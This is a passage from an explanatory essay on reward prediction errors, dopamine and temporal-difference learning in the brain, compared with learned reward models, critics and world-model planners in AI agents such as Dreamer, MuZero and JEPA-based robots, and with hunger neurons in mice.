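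An inherited value can be wrong. Suppose the new bakery inherits the full 0.45 but sells only bread, which gives this person no reward. The error is −0.45, and the weight of "bakery" falls to 0.225. The old bakery shares this weight, so it loses value too, until the world model supplies a feature that tells the shops apart.

Byrnes argues that TD learning can handle long plans because some concepts stay active for the whole period. Otherwise, value would move back only one step per attempt, which seems too slow. At 0.3 seconds per step, a holiday planned a month ahead is about ten million steps away. If "getting cake" is active from when the person leaves home until the first bite, a single visit gives that concept a weight of 0.5, and the idea of getting cake then scores 0.5 even at home.

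The chain should also break sometimes. If a phone alarm reminds someone of an unpleasant appointment while they are trying a step in a maths problem, the unpleasantness is no evidence against the step. Byrnes suggests that the brain briefly sets the learning rate to zero at such moments, and links this to a pause in the firing of certain cells in the striatum.

Byrnes also departs from the textbook definition of value by having the function predict the next override rather than the discounted sum of all later rewards. This makes little difference in the bakery example, where dropping the discount raises the bakery's value after three visits from 0.45 to 0.5. But if a coffee worth another 1 always followed the cake, the textbook value of seeing the cake would approach 1.9, while Byrnes's would approach 1.

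Byrnes's reason is that hurting for forty seconds after stubbing a toe doesn't seem twice as bad in hindsight as hurting for twenty. This is a fact about how people remember pain, and he concedes that either rule can imitate the other if the reward can depend on the value.

### Dopamine moves from the reward to the cue

In the table, the error on tasting the cake shrinks from 1 to 0.25, while an error appears earlier, at the sight of the cake. Dopamine shifted in the same way in the mice that heard a sound before each food pellet. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* describes the same shift in many experiments with arbitrary signals, such as a pattern on a monitor before a drop of juice. The size of the dopamine response also fits a prediction error. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes responses that grow with both the probability and the amount of the reward, and that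 are equal when the expected value is the same. In a task with several steps, reviewed in *Updating dopamine reward signals*, the responses of monkeys' dopamine neurons closely followed the difference between the sum of future rewards and its prediction.

The timing of learning is harder for simple TD models to explain. In the table, both errors change within the same few visits. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* found that in mice the dopamine response to a predicted reward fell within a single session, while the response to the odour that predicted it took weeks to grow. The mice had learned to lick in anticipation long before that.

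All these results are correlations between dopamine and a calculated error. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, replacing the reward with dopamine itself. They modified the dopamine neurons of mice to respond to light and placed an optical fibre in the nucleus accumbens. One odour was usually followed by a pulse of light, which released about as much dopamine as a drop of water would, and another was followed by nothing.

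Over days of training, the first odour began to trigger dopamine release, and dopamine dipped when the expected pulse did not come. Both changes were small, about 5% of the response to an unexpected drop of water. Accumbens neurons with D1 dopamine receptors also responded increasingly to the odour, but did not respond directly to the dopamine. Their activity resembled a learned prediction of the pulse.

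Campbell and colleagues then stimulated the D1 neurons of untrained mice with seven patterns of light. Dopamine rose briefly when the stimulation started and dipped when it stopped. This response was close to what the TD formula gives if D1 activity represents value. Since the mice were untrained, the circuit that compares successive values seems to be innate, while the values are learned.

The fit also puts the discount factor at about 0.53 per second. At that rate, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 0.2% of its full value, so chaining from moment to moment would hardly connect a bakery door to a cake that comes after a wait in a queue. Another laboratory's estimate of about 0.9 would leave 35%. If the lower figure is right, the brain has more need of something like Byrnes's long-lasting concepts, unless other circuits discount much less.

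This experiment is the best evidence that a dopamine signal can train a value function in the striatum. The cue was an odour, though, which an animal can recognise without a rich world model, so the experiment doesn't show that the trained function takes abstract concepts as input.

### Dopamine ramps and values from the world model

Dopamine ramps provide evidence about world models. When a rat or mouse runs towards a place where it expects a reward, dopamine often rises steadily along the way, even after the animal has mastered the task. TD learning doesn't predict this rise, because an animal that knows the value of every place on the route should have no prediction errors left.

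A computational model published in 2026 explains the ramps by giving the brain two estimates of value. The striatum stores cached values, which it learns slowly by TD learning. A separate system, probably in the frontal cortex, infers values from a world model, for example by combining the reward at the goal with the distance to it. The inferred value enters the error in only one place:

δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ [ ½ V_inferred(sₜ₊₁) + ½ V_cached(sₜ₊₁) ] − V_cached(sₜ)

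The simulations used these equal weights. The term in square brackets is the best available estimate of the new state's value. The term after the minus sign contains only the cached value, because the error is used to correct that value.

A world model can speed up the training of the value function. On the second visit to the bakery, the cached value of seeing the cake is 0.5. Suppose the person's world model already predicts the cake correctly and gives the sight of it a value of 1. The average of the two values is 0.75, so the error is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 instead of 0.45, and the bakery's cached value rises to about 0.34 instead of 0.225.

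The same formula produces a ramp early in training, when the cached values are near zero and the inferred values increase towards the goal. With the numbers used here, the errors on the last three steps before the reward would be about 0.36, 0.41 and 0.45. The ramp should flatten as the cached values catch up.

The modellers studied this model only in simulation and compared the results with published recordings. On a simulated track of ten positions, cached values became accurate sooner than under ordinary TD learning. A version that also used the inferred value for the subtracted term learned more slowly than ordinary TD learning.

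Guru and colleagues (2020) found that dopamine ramps in mice appeared soon after the first rewards in a new place, faded over long training, and returned when the experimenters changed which location had the larger reward. Krausz and colleagues (2023) found that getting a reward or missing an expected reward just once at a goal changed the ramp on the rat's next visit, even if the rat came by a different route. Passing value back step by step along the path taken could not have updated the new route so quickly. Kim and colleagues (2020) moved mice abruptly forward in a virtual corridor and saw a burst of dopamine that grew with the length of the jump, as an error signal should.

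The result with different routes is good evidence that information from something like a map reaches the dopamine system. The rest of the model is less certain. The simulations were given the distances to the goal, and the modellers did not specify how the brain computes them. Frontal neurons connect directly to dopamine neurons, but nobody has yet shown that this connection carries inferred values, or that silencing it eliminates the ramps.

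The model supports Byrnes's general idea that the world model helps to train a value function in the striatum, but unlike his account, it has two evaluators. In Byrnes's version, a single value function takes the world model's concepts directly as input. The same ramps might also arise there if the concept of reaching the goal became more active on the way to it.

### Established findings and hypotheses

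Several steps in the cake example are well established. Taste signals reach both the brainstem and the cortex, and Grill's experiments on decerebrate rats show that the brainstem can produce reactions to taste without the forebrain. Animals learn to salivate, freeze or lick in response to cues. Dopamine changes how neurons in the striatum respond to such cues, and much dopamine activity resembles a reward prediction error.

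The switch between override and deferral is Byrnes's toy model. He expects the real circuit to work more like a weighted average of the prediction and the brainstem's own evidence. He also hypothesizes that the brain contains hundreds of separate predictors, each with its own supervisor. He places the value function in most of the striatum, and the visceral predictors in parts of the amygdala, the lateral septum and the outer shell of the nucleus accumbens.

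Some evidence supports separate predictors. Lischinsky and colleagues (2023) found that two groups of amygdala cells with different embryonic origins respond in different circumstances and connect to different targets. Verharen and colleagues (2020) described dopamine neurons that fire in bursts when something unpleasant happens. Most of the regions these neurons supply are ones where Byrnes expects visceral predictors. In fruit flies, according to Asterisk, about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron each supply their own compartment of a learning centre called the mushroom body.

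These findings show that the brain has enough specialised wiring for such an array, but none shows a predictor in a mammal learning from one specific reaction, such as goosebumps. Byrnes says he has no very solid evidence either way. He also dropped an earlier argument based on the diversity of dopamine neurons after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw pointed out that the results of a study Byrnes had cited had another explanation. Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details".

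Songbirds are a clearer case of a learned representation contributing to a teaching signal. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song or further from it, and these error signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate. The bird's innate urge to copy therefore relies on a memory as the standard of comparison. This supports the idea that an innate system can use something learned to produce further training signals, although birdsong is a specialised skill and may have its own mechanisms.

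### Learning backwards from the reward

A rival account still treats dopamine as a teaching signal but rejects TD learning. In the bakery example, every visit had the same learning rate, 0.5. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the time between rewards affects how much a mouse learns from each one. Thirsty mice heard a short tone before each drop of sugar water. One group waited about 60 seconds between trials and the other about 600.

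The mice with short waits needed an average of 94 trials before they began to lick at the tone, while those with long waits needed 8.8. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 trials, respectively. Ten times the wait produced about ten times the learning per reward, so both groups needed roughly the same total time. This proportional relationship held for waits from 30 to 600 seconds but weakened at an hour, when mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3. Another group had short waits but only six trials a day, the same number as the mice with long waits. It still learned slowly, so the number of rewards per day doesn't explain the difference.

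Burke and colleagues explain this with a model called ANCCR, in which the brain looks back from each reward and asks how often a given cue came before it. Bayes' rule then turns the answer into a forecast:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

Suppose a person ate cake ten times in a year, and on eight of those occasions had just entered a bakery. The backward probability is 0.8. If the person entered a bakery sixteen times that year, the forecast is 0.8 × 10/16 = 0.5, so half of all visits should lead to cake. This calculation works only if the brain estimates all three quantities over the same period. When rewards are rare, each reward must therefore carry more weight in the estimates, which gives the proportional rule.

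The researchers, who had also invented ANCCR, found that it fitted the behaviour better than the standard TD model they tested. When they added the proportional rule to the TD model by hand, it came fairly close, though it still needed more total time to learn when rewards were further apart. The experiment is strong evidence against a fixed learning rate, but weaker evidence against prediction errors. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, reached a related conclusion from behaviour in several species: animals learn from how much a cue narrows down the time of the reward, not simply from the number of pairings.

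Other experiments point towards TD learning. Qian and colleagues weakened the link between a cue and a reward by giving extra rewards. The link weakened more when the extra rewards came without a cue than when another cue preceded them, which they took as evidence that the brain predicts forwards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as one, in which case the cued rewards would weaken the link less under ANCCR too. Campbell and colleagues present their circuit as a counterpoint to such doubts about TD learning. Their results show that the circuit can compute a temporal difference when an experimenter stimulates it, but not how much natural learning depends on that computation.

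Byrnes's account could still hold under a different learning rule. In ANCCR, an innate signal could still determine which events count as rewards, and the brain would still learn which cues precede them. Deferral is the part most at risk, because ANCCR updates the link between cue and reward only when a reward arrives, whereas deferral allows one prediction to correct another between rewards.

O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, interpret the same dopamine signals differently. They argue that goals come first, and that the brain evaluates things differently depending on whether it is choosing a goal or pursuing one. While choosing, a person carefully weighs benefits against drawbacks. Once a goal is active, each bit of progress towards it releases dopamine, even if the goal is as pointless as finishing a game of solitaire. This would explain a signal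 that rises as an animal nears its destination. It also suggests that the sight of a bakery should cause a larger response in someone who has set out to buy cake than in someone who came in to ask for directions. Byrnes would expect the same difference, because the concept of getting cake is active only in the customer, so this comparison alone could not decide between the two accounts.

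## Learned reward and value functions in artificial agents

The code of an artificial agent shows which signals are fixed, which functions are learned, and which of these train the others. Nobody can yet get this information from a brain. Designers of programs that play board games have left more and more of the evaluation to learning. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a handwritten scoring function. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a neural network that had learned to predict the winner from a position. The rules of Go still fixed the reward, a win or a loss, and specified the exact result of each move.

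DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, learns the effects of its moves. It turns a position into a latent state, predicts the latent state that each move leads to, and estimates the reward, the value and the most promising next moves. The latent states are trained only to make these estimates accurate, not to reproduce the board, so they don't need to distinguish positions that call for the same moves and have the same expected rewards.

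### How a Dreamer agent learns to evaluate

The Dreamer agents, also from Google DeepMind, form their latent states mainly by reconstructing and predicting their sensory inputs, which is closer to Byrnes's account of the cortex. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, DreamerV3. Its world model includes a reward model, its critic is the value function, and its actor chooses actions.

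At each step t, the agent receives an input xₜ, such as an image from a game. Its latent state sₜ consists of a memory hₜ, which summarises what came before, and a code zₜ, which adds information from the new image. The model also predicts the code from the memory alone, so it can simulate future steps without images by repeatedly picking an action, updating the memory and predicting the next code.

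Training reduces a number called the loss. For each step, the world model's loss has three parts:

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | sₜ) − ln p(rₜ | sₜ) − ln p(cₜ | sₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ)) ])

The total loss is L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep, summed over the steps of a recorded sequence and averaged over the codes the model might have sampled.

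L_pred is low when the model gives high probability to the actual image, reward rₜ and flag cₜ, which is 1 if the game continues and 0 if it ends. Its middle term trains the reward model. In L_dyn and L_rep, q is the model's probability distribution over codes given the image, and p is its prediction of that distribution without the image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ. The "stop-gradient" sg holds one of them fixed during an update, so L_dyn improves the prediction while L_rep makes the codes easier to predict. Both terms stop affecting training once the divergence falls below 1.

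To train the critic and the actor, Dreamer starts from a remembered situation and imagines 16 steps. The reward model supplies a reward for each step, and the critic supplies a value v for each state. Dreamer combines them into a target for the critic, here with the indexing of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

Rₜ = rₜ + γ cₜ [ (1 − λ) vₜ₊₁ + λ Rₜ₊₁ ]

In this formula, rₜ is the reward for the action taken at step t. At the end of the imagined sequence, R is the critic's value. λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the target depends on the rest of the imagined sequence rather than on the critic's estimate of the next state.

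Suppose an agent imagines walking to a tree and then chopping it for a reward of 1, and expects no further reward. The critic values the state just before the chop at 0.6. If γ is 0.9 and λ is 0.5, the target for the state one step earlier is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.72. Using only the critic's estimate would give 0.54, and using only the imagined reward would give 0.9. The computational model of dopamine ramps similarly averages a stored value and one inferred from a world model.

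The critic outputs probabilities for a range of possible returns, and v is their average. Its loss is

L_critic = −Σ ln p(Rₜ | sₜ)

Dreamer also applies this loss, with a weight of 0.3, to recorded sequences with their real rewards. The fixed reward therefore keeps correcting the critic directly as well as through the reward model. Another term keeps the critic close to a slow-moving average of its earlier versions, because the critic learns from targets that contain its own predictions.

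The actor's loss is

L_actor = −Σ [ sg((Rₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S)) · ln π(aₜ | sₜ) + η H(π) ]

Here π is the probability of choosing action aₜ. If an imagined action turns out better than the critic predicted, Rₜ − vₜ is positive and training makes the action more likely. This difference is a reward prediction error over several steps. S measures the spread of returns and scales large ones down. H is the randomness of the actor's choices, and its small weight, η (eta) = 0.0003, keeps the actor trying different actions.

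When DreamerV3 acts in the real game, its actor responds to the current latent state without looking ahead. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, uses "background planning" for imagination that improves later behaviour and "decision-time planning" for reasoning about the choice at hand. MuZero's search before each move is decision-time planning, and the rat would be doing the same when weighing up an imagined meal.

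### What Dreamer agents have achieved

DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. On 57 Atari games it outperformed MuZero with a fraction of the computing power. Finding diamonds in the game Minecraft requires a long series of steps, such as gathering wood and making an iron pickaxe, and takes experienced humans about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 found diamonds in all ten training runs within 100 million environment steps, without any human examples. Its controls were somewhat easier than a human player's because it could craft items with single commands and break blocks faster.

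DreamerV3's imagined sequences are 16 steps long, less than a second of Minecraft, which is too short to connect a piece of wood to a pickaxe. The critic makes that connection by estimating the rewards that come after the sequence ends. With a discount factor of 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps (50 seconds) away keeps only about 5% of its value. For longer delays, the agent relies on rewards for twelve milestones on the way to the diamond.

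Hafner and colleagues also found that performance on 14 tasks depended mostly on learning to reconstruct the input, and much less on letting reward and value predictions shape the latent state. So an agent can build most of its world model without reward and attach evaluators to it, as Byrnes supposes the brain does.

DreamerV3 keeps playing the real game while it learns, and new rewards correct its mistakes. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned Minecraft without this correction. It trained on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game. The recordings log events such as crafting a pickaxe, which the researchers used to mark success on 20 tasks. A reward model learned to predict these marks from the world model's activity. The researchers then froze the world model and trained the policy,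 which chooses actions, on imagined sequences in which the reward model supplied every reward.

As a precaution, the design penalises the policy for straying far from human behaviour. As another, the world model was trained on ordinary sequences, because a selection rich in successes could have made it predict success too readily. A later section covers how planning can exploit a learned reward.

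In 1,000 test episodes of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. A policy fine-tuned from Gemma 3, a model trained on images and text, to imitate the same recordings made the pickaxe 11% of the time. Dreamer 4 also did better after the imagined practice than before it, especially on the harder milestones. This is good evidence that a learned reward model can provide the rewards for a whole phase of training. However, the diamond rate is still very low, and the reward model only had to recognise 20 events that appeared in the recordings.

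In Dreamer 4, the reward model and policy can access everything in the world model, but not vice versa. If the world model had access to them, it might learn that being assigned to find iron causes iron to appear. A reproduction of Dreamer 4 in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) has the same one-way access.

A reward model used in imagination usually learns from latent states that include the latest image, but must then predict rewards for states that the world model predicted without one. *Perception into Imagination* (2026) describes a remedy for this mismatch in a navigation agent. The world model uses the recorded actions, without the images, to predict latent states for several steps, and the reward model learns to predict the recorded rewards from those states. This extra training changes only the reward model.

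### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

Dreamer's primary reward comes from a game. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes computing it inside the agent instead. An "intrinsic cost" function measures the agent's immediate discomfort. Cost is reward with the sign reversed, so it is high when the agent is in pain and low when its battery is full. Designers set this function in advance, and training doesn't change it. A trainable critic predicts future intrinsic cost.

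The agent's total cost for a latent state s is

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

Each ICᵢ is one fixed drive, such as avoiding heat or seeking company, and each TCⱼ is one part of the trainable critic. A module called the configurator sets the weights u and v to suit the task. To plan, the agent proposes a series of actions, predicts the states that would follow, adds up their costs and adjusts the actions to lower the total. It then carries out the first action or two and plans again. Over time, a simpler policy can learn to imitate the results of this search.

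The critic learns from a memory that stores each state with its time τ (tau) and intrinsic cost. In the simplest version its loss is

‖ IC(s(τ + δ)) − TC(s(τ)) ‖²

where δ is a delay. Suppose a robot rolls past its charger, and five minutes later a low battery raises its intrinsic cost to 0.8. If the critic had predicted 0.2, the loss is 0.6² = 0.36, and training raises the predicted cost of rolling past the charger. LeCun also allows for a critic that predicts a discounted sum of later costs, which would be an ordinary value function.

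The parts correspond fairly closely to Byrnes's account of the brain and to DreamerV3:

| Part | LeCun's design | Byrnes's account | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of primary reward | Intrinsic cost | Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem | The game or simulator |
| Input to that source | Latent states, perceived or predicted | Bodily and sensory signals, plus some learned predictions | What actually happens in the game |
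| Learned evaluators | Critic with several parts | Value function and many visceral predictors | Reward model and critic |
| World model | Predicts abstract representations | Mostly the cortex | Reconstructs inputs and predicts latent states |
| Choice of action | Search for plans with low cost | Plans persist while their predicted value is high | Actor trained in imagination |

The largest difference is in the second row. In the brain account, taste nerves lead directly to the brainstem, so the innate circuit doesn't need the cortex's learned representations as input. LeCun's intrinsic cost is fixed, but its inputs are latent states whose meaning the agent learns. Millidge and Turner described this obstacle. It seems manageable for a battery reading, since designers can require the world model to predict that number in a fixed place. It is much harder for a drive such as enjoying the joy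 of nearby humans.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) notes that LeCun's proposal doesn't specify how to build such drives, and guesses at one method. People would rate video frames on questions like "Is a human praising me right now?", a network would learn to predict the ratings, and the designers would freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. That part of the intrinsic cost would then be a reward model learned from examples, so calling it hardwired would be misleading.

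The two accounts also map their components to the brain differently. LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, whereas Byrnes thinks that parts of the amygdala hold learned visceral predictors. The accounts are more similar on emotion. LeCun suggests that pain and hunger come from something like the intrinsic cost, while fear and elation can come from a critic's anticipation.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) previewed the design while the training of the critic, the configurator and the use of memory were still undecided. Researchers have since built working versions of the world model and the planner, and some have added learned costs. The systems described below have no configurator and no set of fixed drives such as hunger and pain, though curiosity is a partial exception. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026),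 a Dreamer agent explores to earn internally generated rewards, and separate evaluators learn the external task without influencing the world model or the exploration.

### Planning towards a picture

A person can also tell an agent what to achieve by showing it a picture. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a world model from Meta that learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of unlabelled footage of a robot arm. The robot footage included no rewards and no record of which attempts had succeeded.

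To move a cup, the robot's operator supplies an image of the cup in its new place. An encoder turns both this image and the current camera view into latent states. The planner then tries out many actions in imagination and picks those whose predicted latent state is closest to that of the goal image:

cost = ‖ predicted state − goal state ‖

Designers can write the formula for this cost in advance, even though it uses learned states, because the operator gives the goal as an image and the agent's encoder translates it into a state. If the encoder changed, the agent could encode the image again. But the operator must know what success looks like, and the formula compares whole images, including parts that may not matter.

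The researchers tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training footage, with ten trials per task in each. It picked up a cup and placed it elsewhere in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a robot policy that imitates demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10%. In a separate task that required only grasping the box, the model succeeded in 25% of trials and Octo in none. The comparison shows that planning can work without a learned reward, but the operators helped considerably. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the robot gripping the object and one of the object near its destination. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

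A value function could reduce the need for intermediate goal images, because it could learn how far the agent still has to go, which distance in latent space may not reflect. Two points on either side of a wall may look almost the same even though the route between them is long. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model with 15 million parameters that also plans by distance to a goal image. It plans up to 48 times faster than planners built on large pretrained models, but its distance measure has the same weakness.

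Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, trained the encoder so that distance would represent value. They set

V(s, g) = −‖ E(s) − E(g) ‖

where E is the encoder and g the goal, and gave a reward of −1 for every step spent away from the goal. A state twice as many steps from the goal should therefore lie further from it in latent space, even if the pictures look alike. The training data consisted of random wandering, so they weighted good surprises far more heavily than bad ones. This makes the function learn from the shortest routes in the data rather than the average route.

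The method was tested on getting past a wall through a door, with small or large steps, and on finding a way through unfamiliar mazes. The best version used a distance that can differ by direction, just as walking uphill takes more effort than walking back down. It succeeded in 71% of the wall tests with small steps, 96% of those with large steps, and 63% of the mazes, compared with 55%, 89% and 54% for a model trained only to predict. The gain with small steps is convincing because it comes from 200 tests, but the gain in mazes is only about seven more successes out of 80 and could be chance.

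Learned values were least reliable far from the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving from six steps away to five improves the value by 0.59, but moving from 51 to 50 improves it by only 0.005, a difference that a neural network's errors can easily hide. Training the encoder for value and prediction together gave worse results than training it for value first. Dreamer avoids some of this conflict by giving the value function its own network instead of using distance for both value and prediction.

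Two later systems also add learned costs. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) learns to estimate progress from the order of events in recordings. Using this estimate as the planning cost raised the success rate on a two-room navigation task to 100%, from 97.4% with LeWorldModel. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, the researchers kept ordinary distance as the cost and used progress only to shape the latent states, which still improved the result by 14.2 percentage points. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) scores the whole imagined path. Its training examples include damaged paths that end in the right place, so the cost can learn to penalize a bad route even when the final state is good.

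### Values for robots and computer use

A planner needs to rank similar actions, and even an accurate value function may do this poorly. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) tested this in robots whose model predicts both actions and their visual results. At each decision, the researchers took the robot's preferred movement and six slightly shifted versions. The value function scored the imagined outcome of each movement, and the researchers ran four continuations from each to measure how often it actually led to success.

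The ranking was close to useless. Only one of the measured correlations between predicted and actual success had a confidence interval entirely above zero (0.004 to 0.356), and that correlation was 0.18, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The researchers concluded that the value functions "value states, not candidates". In the illustrated examples, the imagined futures reproduced the consequences that separated good movements from bad ones, so the value functions seem to have been the weaker part. A value function can learn that a cup in the gripper is better than a cup on the floor without learning which of seven nearly identical grips will hold.

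Language-model agents face a similar problem when they operate a computer. WebDreamer, a method by Gu and colleagues, has a language model imagine what will appear on the screen after an action and then judge whether the task is on course. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) tested it with Qwen3-VL-32B in every role. The model proposed three actions, imagined three possible futures for each, and scored them. Imagining futures helped little when the agent already had a tutorial for the task.

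This evaluator relied on the language model's existing knowledge and on written instructions, with no training on rewards from computer tasks. The original code limited its output to 256 tokens, or word fragments, which cut off between 10% and 16% of its judgements before they reached a verdict. The program scored these as 0. The researchers raised the limit to 1,024 tokens. Otherwise, the agent would have rejected some plans because the evaluator's explanation was too long.

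### Fixed checkers and learned reward models

For some tasks, an ordinary program can check the result. A test suite runs code and compares its output with the correct answers. A proof checker such as Lean verifies that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules. Developers can train a language model by giving it a reward of 1 when the check succeeds and 0 when it fails. This reward function stays fixed however much the model reorganises its internal concepts, because its input is the finished code or proof, in a format that the designers chose.

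These tasks are more like chess than like making paperclips, because the designers can state the goal in terms of something the program receives directly. Even so, the tests may miss a bug, and a formal statement may differ from the intended theorem. The checker also doesn't measure how promising a half-finished proof is, but a learned value function can estimate this, much as AlphaGo estimated who would win before the game ended.

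No program can check whether an explanation is clear or a letter is tactful. Developers therefore often ask people to compare two answers and train a reward model r to predict their choices:

p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, it predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices more probable. Developers can then freeze the reward model and use it to train the language model. For the language model, it works like primary reward, though it learned to score from examples and may generalise badly.

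An agent that practises in imagination can need a learned reward model even when its task has a reliable checker, because the checker has access only to real events. *Dream to Remember* (2026) describes robot policies that use both. In the environment, the benchmark reports whether the robot has completed a task. For training inside a world model, a small network predicts success from the latent state, and this prediction is the reward. An imagined attempt ends when the network is more than 90% confident of success, so that the robot cannot keep collecting reward for a finished task. The researchers judged the predictions of another world model, A2World, too inaccurate for training a policy inside it, so they trained no reward model there and relied on the benchmark's signal.

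## Anticipating rewards and responding to new bodily needs

A chess program gets the same reward for every win, but how rewarding a drink is to an animal depends on how thirsty it is. A learned evaluator trained on past rewards can therefore be wrong about current ones. Animals have to anticipate what food and water will do for them and change their evaluations when their needs change, sometimes in response to a need they have never felt before.

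### Hunger neurons respond before the meal

The hypothalamus contains a small group of cells called AgRP neurons, named after agouti-related protein, one of the chemicals they release. They become more active when an animal is short of energy. Even well-fed mice eat voraciously when experimenters activate these neurons, and mice that lose them stop eating. Mice also avoid having them activated, according to *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015). This suggests that hunger is partly a punishment, and that a fall in AgRP activity may work as a reward.

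In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) found that AgRP neurons in hungry mice quieten mostly before the animal starts eating. Researchers had long assumed that these neurons followed hormones and nutrients in the blood, and would therefore quieten gradually over a meal. The team made the neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the light through an optical fibre. Five minutes after mice that had fasted overnight received a pellet of chow, the light was 37% dimmer, and about 96% of the drop had come before the first bite. The glow is an average over many cells, but recordings of the neurons' electrical spikes, in *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, also showed fast responses to food cues.

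A rubber stopper about the size of a pellet had little effect, as did chow when the mouse had not fasted. Peanut butter lowered activity more than chow did, by 54% in fasted mice and by 24% even in mice that had eaten freely. When fasted mice could see and smell peanut butter in a container but not reach it, activity was down 39% after two minutes. When the peanut butter was hidden under the cage, so that the mice could only smell it, activity fell 12% and recovered within eight minutes. If the experimenters gave a mouse chow and removed it after two minutes, activity rose again, but more than ten times as slowly as it had fallen.

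Chen and colleagues concluded that the neurons change their activity in anticipation of a meal's effect. The drop appeared in each mouse's first trial, but the mice already knew chow and had encountered peanut butter in their home cages, so this doesn't show that the drop is innate. Chocolate was new to them and also caused a drop the first time, so some of the response may not require experience with the particular food. But the response to chocolate became faster over four trials, which suggests that learning contributed.

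Nicholas Betley's laboratory tested the role of learning more directly by giving mice gels with and without calories, as Neuroscience News' *Shutting Off Hunger's Alarm System* describes. After the mice had experienced a food's calories once, its sight and smell were enough to reduce the neurons' activity. If no calories followed, this learned drop lasted about 200 seconds.

### The drop lasts only if calories arrive

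In *Dynamics of Gut-Brain Communication Underlying Hunger*, Beutler, Chen and colleagues (2017) showed fasted mice chocolate that they could see and smell but not eat. AgRP activity was down 20% after five minutes but only 7% after twenty, although the chocolate was still there. When the mice could eat the chocolate, activity fell by 29% and was still down 25% after twenty minutes. It stayed low after the experimenters took the chocolate away.

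To find out what sustains the drop, the researchers pumped liquids into the stomachs of fasted mice, bypassing sight, smell and taste. A nutritious drink lowered activity by 20% by the end of the infusion. Water had almost no effect, so stretching the stomach is not enough. Sugar, fat and protein all lowered activity, and more calories produced larger drops. Sucralose, a sweetener without calories, had almost no effect.

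The sight of food lowers AgRP activity for some minutes, and calories in the gut keep it low. This resembles Byrnes's override and deferral, in which an innate circuit follows a prediction until it receives direct evidence.

If the early drop forecasts a meal, it should be larger before larger meals. Beutler and colleagues found this in mice that had received various infusions before seeing chow, but the drop accounted for only about a third of the variation in how much they ate over the next twenty minutes. Making fasted mice ill with a bacterial toxin reduced the drop from 35% to 13% and the meal from 0.57 to 0.10 grams.

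Neurons that drive eating go quiet before eating begins, which seems odd. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* proposes that the neurons leave behind a long-lasting chemical signal, neuropeptide Y, that keeps the animal eating. Chen and colleagues suggested that the animal could also learn to eat the food it finds, because finding food relieves hunger briefly but the hunger returns if the animal doesn't eat.

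AgRP neurons also respond when food disappears. Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, recorded these neurons in mice overnight and removed the food at lights-out. Activity rose within an hour, before the hormones ghrelin, insulin and leptin had changed significantly. Some of the signal probably came from a group of excitatory neurons in another part of the hypothalamus that connect directly to AgRP neurons. These excitatory neurons quieten within seconds when a hungry mouse gets food, and they became more active after the food was removed. When the researchers silenced them over a long period, the mice persistently ate less.

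Walker and colleagues interpret the rise as a prediction of fasting, perhaps prompted by an unsuccessful search for food. But the body has signals besides the three hormones, and an emptying gut might also contribute.

### Thirst neurons respond to the first sips

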